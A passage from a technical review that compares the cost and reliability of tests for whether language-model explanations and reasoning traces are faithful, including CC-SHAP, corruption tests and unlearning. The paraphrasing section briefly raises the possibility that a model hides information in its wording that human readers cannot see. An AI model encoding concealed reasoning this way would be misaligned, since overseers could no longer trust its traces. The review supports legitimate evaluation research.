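| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 s |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 s |
| Random orders, 25 samples | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 s |

Yang and colleagues say that researchers typically use 25, 200 or 2,000 samples. With 200 samples, two runs on the same review shared about one of their five most important tokens. The last row takes more computation than its sample count suggests, because each "sample" there is a whole ordering and requires an evaluation for every token. Stability was much worse for texts of 20 tokens than for shorter ones, and it kept falling as texts got longer.

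The similarity of 0.99 from 1,000 samples need not contradict this, because that test had only 20 parts. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the few largest scores, while a rank correlation counts the order of every token, including many with scores close to zero. Mean squared difference can hide the problem altogether. With 25 KernelSHAP samples, it rounded to 0.00 between runs, although the rankings were almost unrelated.

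Yang and colleagues compute good estimates once, using 25 random orders per text, and train a second model on them to predict the scores from the text. This model takes less than 50 milliseconds per review, over 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, and always gives the same scores for the same text. They found that 5,000 training texts were enough, but at 184 seconds each, computing the training scores for that many reviews would take about 255 hours on one graphics card. Each new classifier also needs its own training set.

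### CC-SHAP

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) applied Shapley values to written explanations. Its metric, CC-SHAP, is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should depend on the same parts of the input as the answer. It works for explanations that a model writes after answering and for reasoning traces that it writes beforehand.

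CC-SHAP starts by estimating a score for how much each input token contributed to the probability of the answer. It then divides each score by the sum of all the scores' absolute values. The results lie between −1 and 1 and show each token's share of the total influence. For "not bad overall", the scores of 0.27, −0.03 and 0.06 become 0.75, −0.08 and 0.17.

CC-SHAP then repeats the attribution for every token of the explanation, using the same input tokens each time, and averages the shares. The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's average shares. If the explanation's shares were 0.70, −0.10 and 0.20, the score would be almost exactly 1. If they were 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, it would be 0.14, because the explanation would depend mainly on "bad" while the answer depended on "not".

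Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency because it doesn't establish that the same internal process produced both texts. A model could give the input tokens the same weight in its answer and its explanation while using entirely different parameters for each. They regard agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they make the same criticism of earlier tests that edit the input and compare outputs. Agreement may not even be necessary, since an explanation may depend heavily on a word simply because it quotes that word.

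*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) lists the running time of CC-SHAP as O(2ⁿ) for n input tokens and that of CC-LIME, its LIME-based version, as O(n). The exponential figure applies to exact Shapley values. Parcalabescu and Frank's implementation samples only 2n + 1 subsets, or 201 for a 100-token prompt, so the number of evaluations grows linearly with input length. It still took about four minutes per example, so they used only 100 examples from each of five tasks, though they covered 11 models. Zaman and Srivastava, who later tested CC-SHAP's diagnosticity, measured about five minutes per example.

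So few samples could also distort the scores. On Yelp, two runs of KernelSHAP with 200 samples had a correlation of 0.16 on the same prediction. With an estimator that noisy, independent estimates for an answer and an explanation would also have a correlation of only about 0.16, even if their true attributions were identical. Parcalabescu and Frank used a different estimator, other models and cosine similarity, so this figure doesn't apply directly to their scores, but noise would also move those scores towards zero. On three of their tasks, the models' average scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, and most were within 0.15 of zero. Noise in the estimates may explain some of that apparent inconsistency.

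Across three repeats of the tests on 100 examples with seven models, CC-SHAP varied very little, which is reassuring about the averages. But a bias towards zero would be much the same in every run, so repetition wouldn't reveal it. A stable average is also little evidence that the score of any single explanation is reliable.

Different implementations can also give very different results. Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, tested their own version of CC-SHAP, which uses randomly sampled subsets, on 40 emails. Llama-2-7B averaged 0.97 on phishing emails and 0.98 on legitimate ones. On Parcalabescu and Frank's three tasks, the same model averaged between −0.11 and −0.04 for explanations written after the answer. Emails differ from those tasks, but a gap this large makes it unsafe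 to compare CC-SHAP scores across studies. The model also recognized only 40% of the phishing emails, so its high scores didn't indicate good judgment.

### Replacing Shapley values

*Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) keeps the structure of CC-SHAP but changes the attribution method so that it can use far more data. Its Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank is built from multiple-choice questions. A model answers each question and then writes five explanations, and the bank stores attributions for all six texts. The first version had about 23,000 decisions. The revised version (2026) has about 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations.

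One substitute for Shapley values is LIME, run on 500 altered copies of each prompt. The other, layer integrated gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each token over 25 steps from a blank input to the real one. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, which together take roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so 25 steps take about as much as 75 forward passes. LIME needs only the model's output probabilities, while the gradient method also needs access to its weights.

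Admoni and colleagues report that CC-LIME takes about one minute per example, compared with four for CC-SHAP. For prompts under 250 tokens, CC-LIME uses more samples than CC-SHAP (500 copies rather than 2n + 1), so sample count can't explain its shorter running time there. Different hardware or software may explain it. CC-LIME also attributes each output as a whole, while CC-SHAP computes separate scores for every token of the explanation.

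The two substitutes, LIME and gradients, often disagree, and they picked the same most important token only about a fifth of the time. To score consistency, Admoni and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the attributions for the answer and those for the explanation. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the average for LLaMA-3.1-8B was 18.5 with LIME and 41.7 with gradients (both multiplied by 100), so the model's explanations appear more than twice as consistent with gradients. Noise may cause part of the gap, since LIME draws its altered copies at random and the gradient method has no sampling error.

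Noise also complicates Admoni and colleagues' argument that rank correlation is better than cosine similarity at telling good explanations from bad ones. They point to its wider gap between the best and worst of five explanations. With LIME on ECQA, the average cosine scores were 8.7 and 7.7, while the rank correlations were 31.8 and 5.1. But completely random rankings of 60 tokens would produce an average gap of about 30, so a gap of 27 is not by itself evidence of real differences.

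Their training experiment provides better evidence. They fine-tuned models to prefer the highest-scoring explanation over the lowest-scoring one. With LIME scores as the training signal, LLaMA-3.1-8B's average rose from 18.2 to 20.2 on new ECQA questions and from 12.0 to 15.0 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Pure noise would not have produced those gains, so the LIME scores must contain some information the model can learn from.

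The gains did not carry over between attribution methods. When models were trained with a gradient-based signal and scored with LIME, the ECQA average stayed at 17.7 after training on ECQA and rose only to 18.1 after training on ARC-Easy. The ARC-Easy average fell from 13.7 to 13.5 after training on ARC-Easy. If both methods measured one general kind of consistency, training on either should have improved both scores, so the models seem to have learned to score well under a particular method.

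Admoni and colleagues do not compare either substitute directly with CC-SHAP. They mention KernelSHAP when discussing transfer between methods, but they report results only for models trained with gradients and scored with LIME. It is therefore unknown whether CC-LIME or the gradient version would rank explanations as CC-SHAP does. CC-SHAP takes four minutes per example, so running it on 100 of the bank's examples would take less than seven hours.

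### Four orderings per prediction

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, kept Shapley values but reduced the sampling. They asked four language models to predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and licence expirations from tables of data, and estimated Shapley values for 250 rows of each dataset from four random orderings of the features. To hide a feature, they replaced its value with values from five typical rows.

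For the loan data, which has 21 features, they calculate that their method needs 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls per row. They put KernelSHAP at 5 × 21² = 2,205, about five times as many. Both numbers come from formulas, not measurements. The first formula counts 22 evaluations per ordering, but the rule they use to arrive at four orderings allows about 42, as it would if the software ran each ordering in both directions. With 42 evaluations, their method would need 840 calls per row, and KernelSHAP would need about 2.6 times as many. KernelSHAP's number of calls also depends on how many samples the user chooses.

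AlMarri and colleagues say that the attributions remain faithful at this budget, but they don't test this claim or compare four orderings with a larger number. They acknowledge that the values may vary with the budget and the background rows, and that an experiment varying them would strengthen their claims. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives a reason to run one, because it found that explanations vary with the background rows and the estimator even with 100 background rows and budgets of up to 1,024. Running each ordering in both directions would make four orderings more accurate than so few would normally be, provided that the features interact mainly in pairs.

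The missing check matters because AlMarri and colleagues used the estimates to judge the models' self-explanations. They asked each model whether a feature had a positive, neutral or negative effect, and derived the reference answer from the correlation between the feature's values and its Shapley values across the 250 rows. Correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 counted as neutral. The models agreed with the reference for 25 to 57% of features on average, where guessing would give 33%. Random errors in the Shapley values shrink correlations towards zero, so some features with a real effect could have been labelled neutral, and a model that described them correctly would have been marked wrong.

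## What do tests that alter a trace or the model cost?

Tests of written reasoning alter either the trace or the model and check whether the answer changes. For short traces and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the fastest tests take about 0.04 seconds per example and the slowest about 20 minutes, nearly 30,000 times as long. The fast tests only require the model to read an altered trace. The others involve having a model write new text, repeating an attribution for many tokens, or training the model to forget each step in turn.

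### Four ways to corrupt a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four corruption tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and illustrated them with a trace that calculates 5! in three sentences. The first sentence expands 5! to 1×2×3×4×5, the second gives the product as 120, and the third gives 120 as the final answer.

Early answering cuts the trace short and prompts the model for its answer. In the illustration, only the first sentence is left and the model answers 50, which suggests that it needed the missing sentences. If it had still answered 120, the rest of the trace might have been post-hoc, written after the answer was settled. The test needs one call to the model. For a multiple-choice question, that call is a single forward pass, because the researcher can read the probability of each option without generating text.

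To add a mistake, a helper model rewrites one sentence of the trace to contain an error, such as a product of 100. The tested model continues the trace from there and then answers. If the answer changes (to 100 in this example), that counts as a sign of faithfulness, because the model is evidently not ignoring its trace. The test takes one call to the helper for the faulty sentence and two to the tested model, for the rest of the trace and the answer. Lanham and colleagues estimated that the helper produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. When it doesn't, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model is ignoring its trace.

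Paraphrasing takes the same three calls, but the helper rewords the beginning of the trace, for example changing "1x2" to "1 times 2". In this test, an unchanged answer counts as faithful. If the answer changes, the model might be storing information in its choice of words that a human reader can't see. The helper doesn't see the question, so it is unlikely to steer the trace towards a correct answer. A model that ignores its trace also passes, so a pass alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

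The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with dots and needs one call. Lanham and colleagues used it to check whether traces help only because the extra tokens give the model more computation. Dots did not raise accuracy on any of their eight tasks, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Later studies score the test differently. For example, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, as the early-answering test does.

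### One cut or several

Early answering can cut the trace at one point or several. Lanham and colleagues cut after every sentence, so the 5! trace needs three extra answers, with none, one and two of its sentences visible. They plotted how often the model's early answer matched its final answer against the share of the trace it had seen, and measured the area over the curve. A larger area means the answer depends more on the trace. If the answers match 40% of the time with no trace, 50% after one sentence, 90% after two and 100% after all three, the area is 0.30, with straight lines between the points. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the areas ranged from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems.

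Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, still cut after every sentence. The extra cuts add little reading if the software reuses stored computation.

Sun and colleagues cut the trace only once, removing a third of it. They intend the cut to come before the trace reaches its answer, but removing a fixed fraction can't guarantee that. Removing the last third of the 5! trace would delete only the closing sentence and leave "= 120" in place. The model's answer would then hardly change, even if it depended entirely on the trace.

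The version that needs the least computation removes the whole trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) uses one call that requests only the answer, and scores a trace 1 if this answer differs from the one the model gave after reasoning and 0 otherwise. Lanham and colleagues used the same check to compare models of different sizes because the full tests would have taken too much computation. They had found that it predicted how the full tests ranked their eight tasks. The check can't show which part of a trace mattered, and asking for only the answer may itself change how the model handles the question.

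A score of 0 or 1 also discards information that the same call already provides. Sun and colleagues instead use the change in answer probability, a score they take from Zaman and Srivastava. If p(L) is the model's score for option L, the probability of the originally chosen option i is

zᵢ = exp(p(Lᵢ)) / Σ exp(p(L)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The faithfulness score is zᵢ − zᵢ′, where zᵢ′ is the same quantity after the corruption. If the probability of the chosen option falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the score is 0.35, whereas a test that looks only at the chosen option would record no change. For paraphrasing, the best score is close to zero.

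### Corrupting each step

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply a graded score to individual steps. They alter one step, for instance by changing "15×2 = 30" to "15×2 = 32", delete everything after it, and compare the model's confidence with its confidence after the intact trace. Confidence here is a margin between logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

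LD = (highest logit of a correct answer − highest logit of any other) / S.

The metric, normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), is the percentage by which this margin falls:

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

If the correct answer leads by 6 after the intact trace and by 3 after the altered one, NLDD is 50. If a wrong answer leads by 3 after the alteration instead, NLDD is 150. A negative value means the alteration made the model more confident in the correct answer.

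Both margins are divided by S, the average spread of the model's logits on intact traces, so S cancels out of the ratio. Ye and colleagues say that S makes scores comparable between models, but any comparability comes from dividing by the intact margin. That division makes the score erratic when the intact margin is small, and they excluded only margins below a millionth. Llama-3.1-8B's score averaged 96.7 on school maths problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 69 to 122.

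The test by Ye and colleagues needs little computation. Scoring a trace takes at most six forward passes, one for the intact trace and one for each of up to five altered versions. They discard edits that change the length by more than two tokens or make the text much less predictable, which reduces the risk of measuring the model's reaction to strange text. Checking predictability also requires running the edited text through the model.

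They tested three models of 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of bracket matching, logic puzzles and school maths. Their main finding is that corruption does the most damage 70 to 85% of the way through the trace, at what they call the "reasoning horizon". They report that later steps contribute little or even reduce confidence in the correct answer, and suggest it might be possible to remove them.

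The individual results are less tidy:

| Task | Steps | Peak for Llama | Peak for DeepSeek | Peak for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The peaks come 82% of the way through on average, but only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. On the logic puzzles, two of the three models peaked at the last step, so there were no later steps to remove. The plots in the paper's appendix mark some peaks at different steps, such as step 6 instead of step 11 for Llama on bracket matching.

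This design makes even a clear peak hard to interpret. Corrupting step 3 of 12 also deletes steps 4 to 12, so a large fall in confidence may come from the missing steps. Corrupting step 11 leaves ten correct steps in place, so a small fall may only mean that those ten were enough. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest replacing the corrupted step while keeping the later ones. Early answering would be a simpler way to test whether the last steps are dispensable, by cutting intact traces at the horizon and checking the answers.

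### Making the model forget a step

Corrupting a trace doesn't remove information from the model's weights, so the model may reconstruct a deleted sentence. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove a reasoning step's content from the weights.

They have the model answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing a trace, and keep only the questions where both answers agree. They split the trace into sentences and train the model to be less likely to produce one of them. Then they ask the question again, without a trace. A changed answer counts as evidence that the model used that sentence's content. They restore the original weights before testing the next sentence, so an eight-sentence trace needs eight rounds of training.

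The training minimizes a loss with two parts. The first is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β),

where p_new is the probability of the sentence under the model being trained, p_old is its probability under the original model, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the sentence becomes less likely, but the pressure weakens as p_new shrinks, which limits the damage. The second part penalizes changes in the model's predictions on four sentences from other traces. Training lasts for five updates and adjusts only one type of weight matrix, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. The part of the loss that drives forgetting covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because targeting every word often made the models lose the ability to write out reasoning at all.

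The hard score for a trace is 1 if forgetting any one of its sentences changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft score for a sentence is the fall in the probability of the original answer when the model forgets that sentence. Both scores use the answer the model gives without a trace. The test therefore can't be used when the model gives a different answer after reasoning, as Zaman and Srivastava note in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). This excludes the cases where the trace most clearly mattered, and every remaining trace gets a 0 from the one-call check that removes the whole trace.

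Tutek and colleagues tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Depending on the model and dataset, making the model unlearn at least one sentence of the trace changed its answer for 22 to 71% of traces. Adding a mistake to the trace changed the answer for 16 to 65%. Unlearning had the higher rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

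Unlearning also affected what the models wrote. Tutek and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare traces from before and after unlearning in cases where the answer had changed both with and without a new trace. It judged that the two traces supported different answers in 67 to 94% of these cases. People's ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the soft score, so a step that people find convincing may not have much influence on the model's answer.

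### Did the training break something else?

An answer could also change because the training damaged the model in general. Tutek and colleagues used three controls. First, they checked that the model had forgotten the sentence, and found that the sentence's probability fell by 19 to 72% on average. Second, they asked the model 20 other questions from the same dataset, and 95 to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same. Third, they measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and found that it fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. They ran MMLU for only ten traces per combination because running it after every unlearned sentence would have taken too much computation.

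Even with a 95% pass rate on the second control, collateral damage can inflate the hard score, because a trace counts as faithful if forgetting any one of its sentences flips the answer. For Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, forgetting a sentence flipped an unrelated answer 4.3% of the time. If each of 8.5 sentences is an independent chance of such a flip, collateral damage alone could make about 31% of traces look faithful, the same as the model's actual score.

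Damage can't be the whole explanation. Making that model forget a single sentence from a trace flipped its answer to the trace's question 14.3% of the time on that dataset, over three times the rate for unrelated questions. The ratio was at least as high in the other 15 combinations of model and dataset. Flips probably cluster on questions where the model was already unsure, so they aren't independent and the 31% estimate is too high. Still, some traces probably count as faithful by accident, and this is more likely for traces with more sentences.

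The hard score also depends heavily on how strong the training is. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on 30 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Learning rate | Fall in the sentence's probability | Unrelated answers unchanged | Traces scored as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.00001 | 35.2% | 97.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.00003 | 66.0% | 91.2% | 60.0% |
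| 0.00005 | 75.7% | 81.2% | 70.0% |

Tutek and colleagues chose the strongest setting that left about 95% of unrelated answers unchanged. Across all their settings, the fall in the sentence's probability correlated at about 0.93 with the share of faithful traces. They take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful, since more thorough forgetting changes more answers. But stronger training also does more collateral damage, which would produce the same pattern. They call the score a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changed answers come from the intended forgetting. The score seems more useful for comparing sentences under one setting than for estimating what share of a model's traces are faithful.

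Arithmetic is another problem for this test. Sun and colleagues point out that numbers and operators appear in many other calculations, so suppressing them may not erase a particular step and may disrupt unrelated calculations. Making a model forget that 1×2×3×4×5 = 120 could damage its multiplication in general, so the test is poorly suited to the trace used to illustrate the other four tests.

### Measured times

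Sun and colleagues timed six tests on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and averaged the results over three models and two multiple-choice datasets. The last column multiplies their times by 1,000:

| Test | Time per example | Main work | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.042 s | One answer from the tested model | 42 seconds |
| Early answering (one cut) | 0.043 s | One answer from the tested model | 43 seconds |
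| Adding a mistake | 3.88 s | A helper model writes the altered trace | 65 minutes |
| Paraphrasing | 5.42 s | A helper model writes the reworded trace | 90 minutes |
| CC-SHAP | 5 min | Attributions for the answer and the explanation | 3.5 days |
| Unlearning | 20 min | Separate training for every step | 13.9 days |

On one graphics card, 1,000 examples therefore take under a minute with the cheapest tests and about two weeks with unlearning.

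The first large gap, a factor of about 90, arises because models write more slowly than they read. Each second, an A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations and move up to 2 trillion bytes. By the approximations given earlier, a model with 7 billion parameters could read 300 tokens in about 0.014 seconds but would need at least a second to write 150. Real software is slower at both, but the ratio is about right. Paraphrasing probably takes longer than adding a mistake because the helper writes more text. Sun and colleagues count only two calls for each of these tests, one to the helper and one to get the answer. If the tested model also had to write the rest of the trace, as in the original design, both tests would take longer.

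The times for the two fastest tests can't include generating the original trace, which would take far longer than 0.04 seconds. Someone who starts with only a list of questions will therefore spend much more time generating the traces than running either test on them.

CC-SHAP takes about 77 times as long as the test that adds a mistake to the trace. Its Shapley estimates require running the model on many partly hidden inputs, though it needs no new text.

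Unlearning takes four times as long again, at 20 minutes. It involves eight steps of five updates each, or 40 updates. If each update uses five texts of 150 tokens, the training arithmetic for a model with 8 billion parameters would take under ten seconds at the card's peak speed. Most of the 20 minutes must therefore go on something else, perhaps restoring the weights, running the controls or inefficient use of the processor. Tutek and colleagues needed about 17 hours and 40 minutes for a dataset of 230 questions, or 4.6 minutes per question, on one or two workstation cards. At that rate, 1,000 examples would take a little over three days. The 20-minute figure is a measurement of one implementation, and faster code could probably reduce it considerably.

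All of these times are for short traces. Traces averaged four sentences in Lanham and colleagues' study and six to nine in Tutek and colleagues' study. Sun and colleagues used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on similar multiple-choice questions. A larger model would take longer on every test, and a longer trace would add the most time to unlearning, which repeats training for every sentence.

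## Are the costlier tests of written reasoning more accurate?

The costlier tests have not been more accurate so far. In the main comparison, the filler-token test, which takes about 0.04 seconds, gave the more faithful of two explanations the higher score 73% of the time. CC-SHAP, which takes about five minutes, did so 55% of the time. However, the filler-token test did no better than chance on two of three tasks when the researchers edited the model's weights, and it was no longer ahead when the model wrote its own explanations. The comparison also left out unlearning, the costliest test.

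### Explanations with a known status

Zaman and Srivastava introduced causal diagnosticity, which extends the diagnosticity score from highlighted words to prose. They edit what the model knows to make one of two explanations unfaithful, because random text wouldn't count as an explanation. In the main experiments, the edit is a line in the prompt that states a new fact.

In one example, the prompt includes the statement that the baseball player Satchel Paige professionally plays hurling, followed by a question about whether he plays baseball. The answer is now "no", and the faithful explanation is "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball." An unfaithful explanation could name cricket instead, which would fit a model given a different fact.

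This version of early answering keeps only the first third of the explanation, "Satchel Paige profess". The probability of "no" falls from 0.96 to 0.05, so the faithful explanation scores 0.91. If the cricket explanation gave "no" a probability of 0.80 and the cut lowered it to 0.05, it would score 0.75, and the test would correctly rank it below the faithful one.

Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks, and the Paige question comes from the fact-checking task. In one example from the analogy task, the model has to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. A model with the true capitals can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France, while a model with false capitals has to rely on Paris being a French city. One object-counting question is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if new facts make the countertop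 a fruit and the grape furniture. The multi-hop task has 200 questions that require several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Caesar had three children, so the answer is the same whether Genghis Khan had seven or eleven.

This design can't score the counterfactual edits test, which inserts a word into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The model has to write a new explanation after each insertion, so the test can't use the prepared pair.

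### Scores and costs

Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average diagnosticity for the two models next to the times that Sun and colleagues measured for similar models:

| Test | Time per example | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.042 s | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Early answering | 0.043 s | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
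| Adding a mistake | 3.88 s | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrasing | 5.42 s | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP (reasoning before the answer) | 5 min | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| CC-SHAP (explanation after the answer) | not timed | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Simulatability | not timed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The filler tokens test was the only one that beat chance on every task with both models. The slower tests that need a helper model were mostly close to chance, and CC-SHAP did little better.

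Simulatability measures whether a smaller model predicts the tested model's answer better with the explanation than without it. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they help the smaller model about equally, and the test can barely distinguish between them.

The analogy scores are the least reliable because the edits often failed on that task, probably because the models already knew the famous capitals. CC-SHAP scored 0.32 on the analogies with Qwen and 0.94 with Gemma. Without the analogies, the filler tokens test averages 0.74 and CC-SHAP, which takes more compute, averages 0.52, a wider gap than when the analogies are included.

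The scores above use the change in the answer's probability, which was usually more accurate than recording only whether the answer changed, without extra computation. Probabilities did better in 12 of 16 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions involved paraphrasing. With Qwen on fact checking, the switch to probabilities raised filler tokens from 0.500 to 0.828 and early answering from 0.496 to 0.756. Ties between yes-or-no results seem to count as half a success, which would explain why so many of the binary tests score almost exactly 0.5.

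### What filler tokens may be detecting

The high scores for filler tokens may have little to do with faithfulness. Each explanation's score is the answer's probability after the full explanation minus its probability after the dots. If both explanations are replaced by the same three dots and lead to the same answer, the amount subtracted is the same for both, and the comparison depends only on which explanation makes the model more confident in that answer. An explanation about hurling agrees with the prompt and one about cricket contradicts it, so the hurling explanation would probably score higher even if the model used neither.

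An additional experiment supports this reading. The main version of the test replaces every character with three dots, so a longer explanation leaves a longer row of dots. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole explanation with a single set of three dots, Qwen's score on fact checking rose from 0.828 to 0.948. The score was also 0.948 when they used stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks, as expected if the subtracted term cancels out. Early answering works the same way in the Paige example, because cutting the two explanations leaves identical text.

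The paraphrasing test counts a fall in probability as a bad sign. An explanation that makes the model more confident leaves more room for a fall, so the same effect would work against this test. This may be why paraphrasing scored below 0.5 on object counting with both models.

The results also changed when Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, which writes the new facts into the model's weights instead of the prompt. On object counting with Qwen, the filler tokens score fell from 0.630 to 0.496, while the CC-SHAP score rose from 0.539 to 0.580. The weight edits were more reliable than the prompts on that task, so these scores are at least as credible as the original ones. The filler tokens score also fell on fact checking, to 0.498, but the weight edits often failed on that task. On analogies, the filler tokens score rose from 0.561 to 0.768, and the test still ranked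 first over the three tasks together. Zaman and Srivastava report that the choice of editing method made no significant difference outside fact checking, but the top-ranked test on object counting did change.

Their check on the edits is also weaker for facts in the prompt. It tests whether the model finds the faithful explanation easier to predict than its rival, but text that repeats a line of the prompt is already easy to predict. A pass therefore shows that the model has read the new fact, but not that it used the fact to answer.

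The prepared explanations are another limitation. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, paraphrasing became the highest-scoring test, with scores from 0.510 to 0.670 on the four tasks, while filler tokens scored between 0.485 and 0.528. These results are hard to interpret because the model's explanations of analogies and object counts often did not reflect the edit. Scores also did not change consistently with model size. On analogies, filler tokens scored 0.934 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, 0.358 with 32 billion and 0.218 with 72 billion, but on object counting the larger models had the higher scores. CC-SHAP was too slow to include in that experiment.

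Unlearning removes content from a model's weights, so it can't remove a fact that the prompt supplies. A fair comparison of unlearning would first have to write the facts into the weights, which is still unreliable on some tasks.

### Training on one metric and measuring the others

Sun and colleagues did include unlearning in a different kind of experiment. They sampled 40 traces per question, scored them with one metric, and fine-tuned the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it over the lowest-scoring one. They then scored new traces with all the metrics. If two metrics reward the same property, training on one should also raise scores on the other.

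The experiment covered three models and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). The unlearning score was the share of a trace's steps for which forgetting the step changed the answer. Training directly on this score raised it by 0.048 on OpenBookQA and 0.033 on LogiQA. Training on the cheaper tests produced part of that gain:

| Metric used for training | Share of the direct gain, OpenBookQA | Share of the direct gain, LogiQA |
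|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 83% | 79% |
| Early answering | 67% | 23% |
| Paraphrasing | 44% | 56% |
| Adding a mistake | 21% | 60% |

At the measured speeds, scoring 40 traces takes less than two seconds with filler tokens and more than 13 hours with unlearning. Filler tokens would therefore be well worth using if they recovered four fifths of the gain. On OpenBookQA, the unlearning score rose in all six runs that trained on filler tokens.

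The LogiQA average is less dependable. It comes mostly from two runs, in which Qwen and Llama were trained to imitate the best traces and gained 0.103 and 0.080. The other four runs averaged a slight loss, and both Gemma runs got worse. The rankings of the other cheap tests also changed between datasets, with early answering second on OpenBookQA and last on LogiQA.

Training on unlearning scores gave steadier results, raising the early-answering and filler-token scores in all 11 runs that Sun and colleagues counted. They conclude that unlearning is the more reliable training target. They left out a twelfth run because its model did badly on all the corruption tests, and in that run both scores fell by about 0.04. Still, 11 out of 12 is a good record and the best argument here for using the costlier test.

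The tests that need little compute sometimes conflicted with each other. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs. Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing test gives higher scores to answers that stay the same when the trace is reworded, while the other corruption tests give higher scores to answers that change when the trace does.

Two metrics can show the same average gain after training and still rank individual traces differently, so the evidence above doesn't establish that they agree on individual traces. Suppose the filler-tokens test scores three traces 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the unlearning test scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If training makes the model's reasoning clearer and adds 0.05 to every score, the average gains match, but the two tests still rank the traces in opposite orders.

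Training probably did more than raise faithfulness scores, since average accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. Sun and colleagues read the traces that had improved most and found that gains shared by several tests that need little compute often came from fixing a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. In one trace, the model had written that gasoline was not specifically related to decaying vegetation but chose it anyway. After training, its reasoning supported that choice, and the early-answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99.

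Sun and colleagues also listed, for each metric, the 20 traces whose scores had risen most. The list for unlearning shared only one to three traces with the list for each corruption test. If all the lists came from the same 400 candidates (100 questions for each of four trained models), two lists would share about one trace by chance. The lists rank traces by improvement rather than by score, but they provide no evidence that a test that needs less computation would pick out the same traces as unlearning.

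Sun and colleagues report that about 95% of the traces that count as faithful under unlearning also count as faithful under the contextual tests, which include the corruption tests and CC-SHAP. This figure would be weak evidence that the tests agree if most of the traces that fail under unlearning also pass the contextual tests.

### Accurate models can look unfaithful

Tests that remove the trace can limit how high a capable model scores for faithfulness. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with its trace and 90% without it. It must be right both times on at least 80% of the questions, so removing the trace can change at most 20% of its answers. A model that is right half the time, with or without its trace, has no such limit and can score much higher.

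Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a strong relationship of this kind. They repeated an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues removed the traces of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Lanham and colleagues had found that the model with 13 billion parameters depended on its trace more than smaller and larger models did. Bentham and colleagues reproduced this pattern in three other families of models under some conditions.

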